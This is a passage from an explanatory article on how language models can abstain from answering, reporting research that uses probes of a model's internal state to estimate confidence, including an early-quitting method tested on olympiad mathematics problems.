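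The smaller model still withheld about a fifth of the easy answers. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they estimated confidence, which was by applying a simple linear formula to the model's internal state after it had read the question. They did not test models that state their confidence in words. Stated confidence may be harder to train, because it tends to reflect how committed a model is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

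A related method lets a model abandon an answer partway through. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, train a small network to read a reasoning model's internal state after each token and estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. The model stops as soon as that estimate falls below the value the designer has assigned to abstaining. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3, a small model, solved 16% when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the other abstention methods tested. The threshold isn't used to train the network, so a designer can raise or lower it without retraining.
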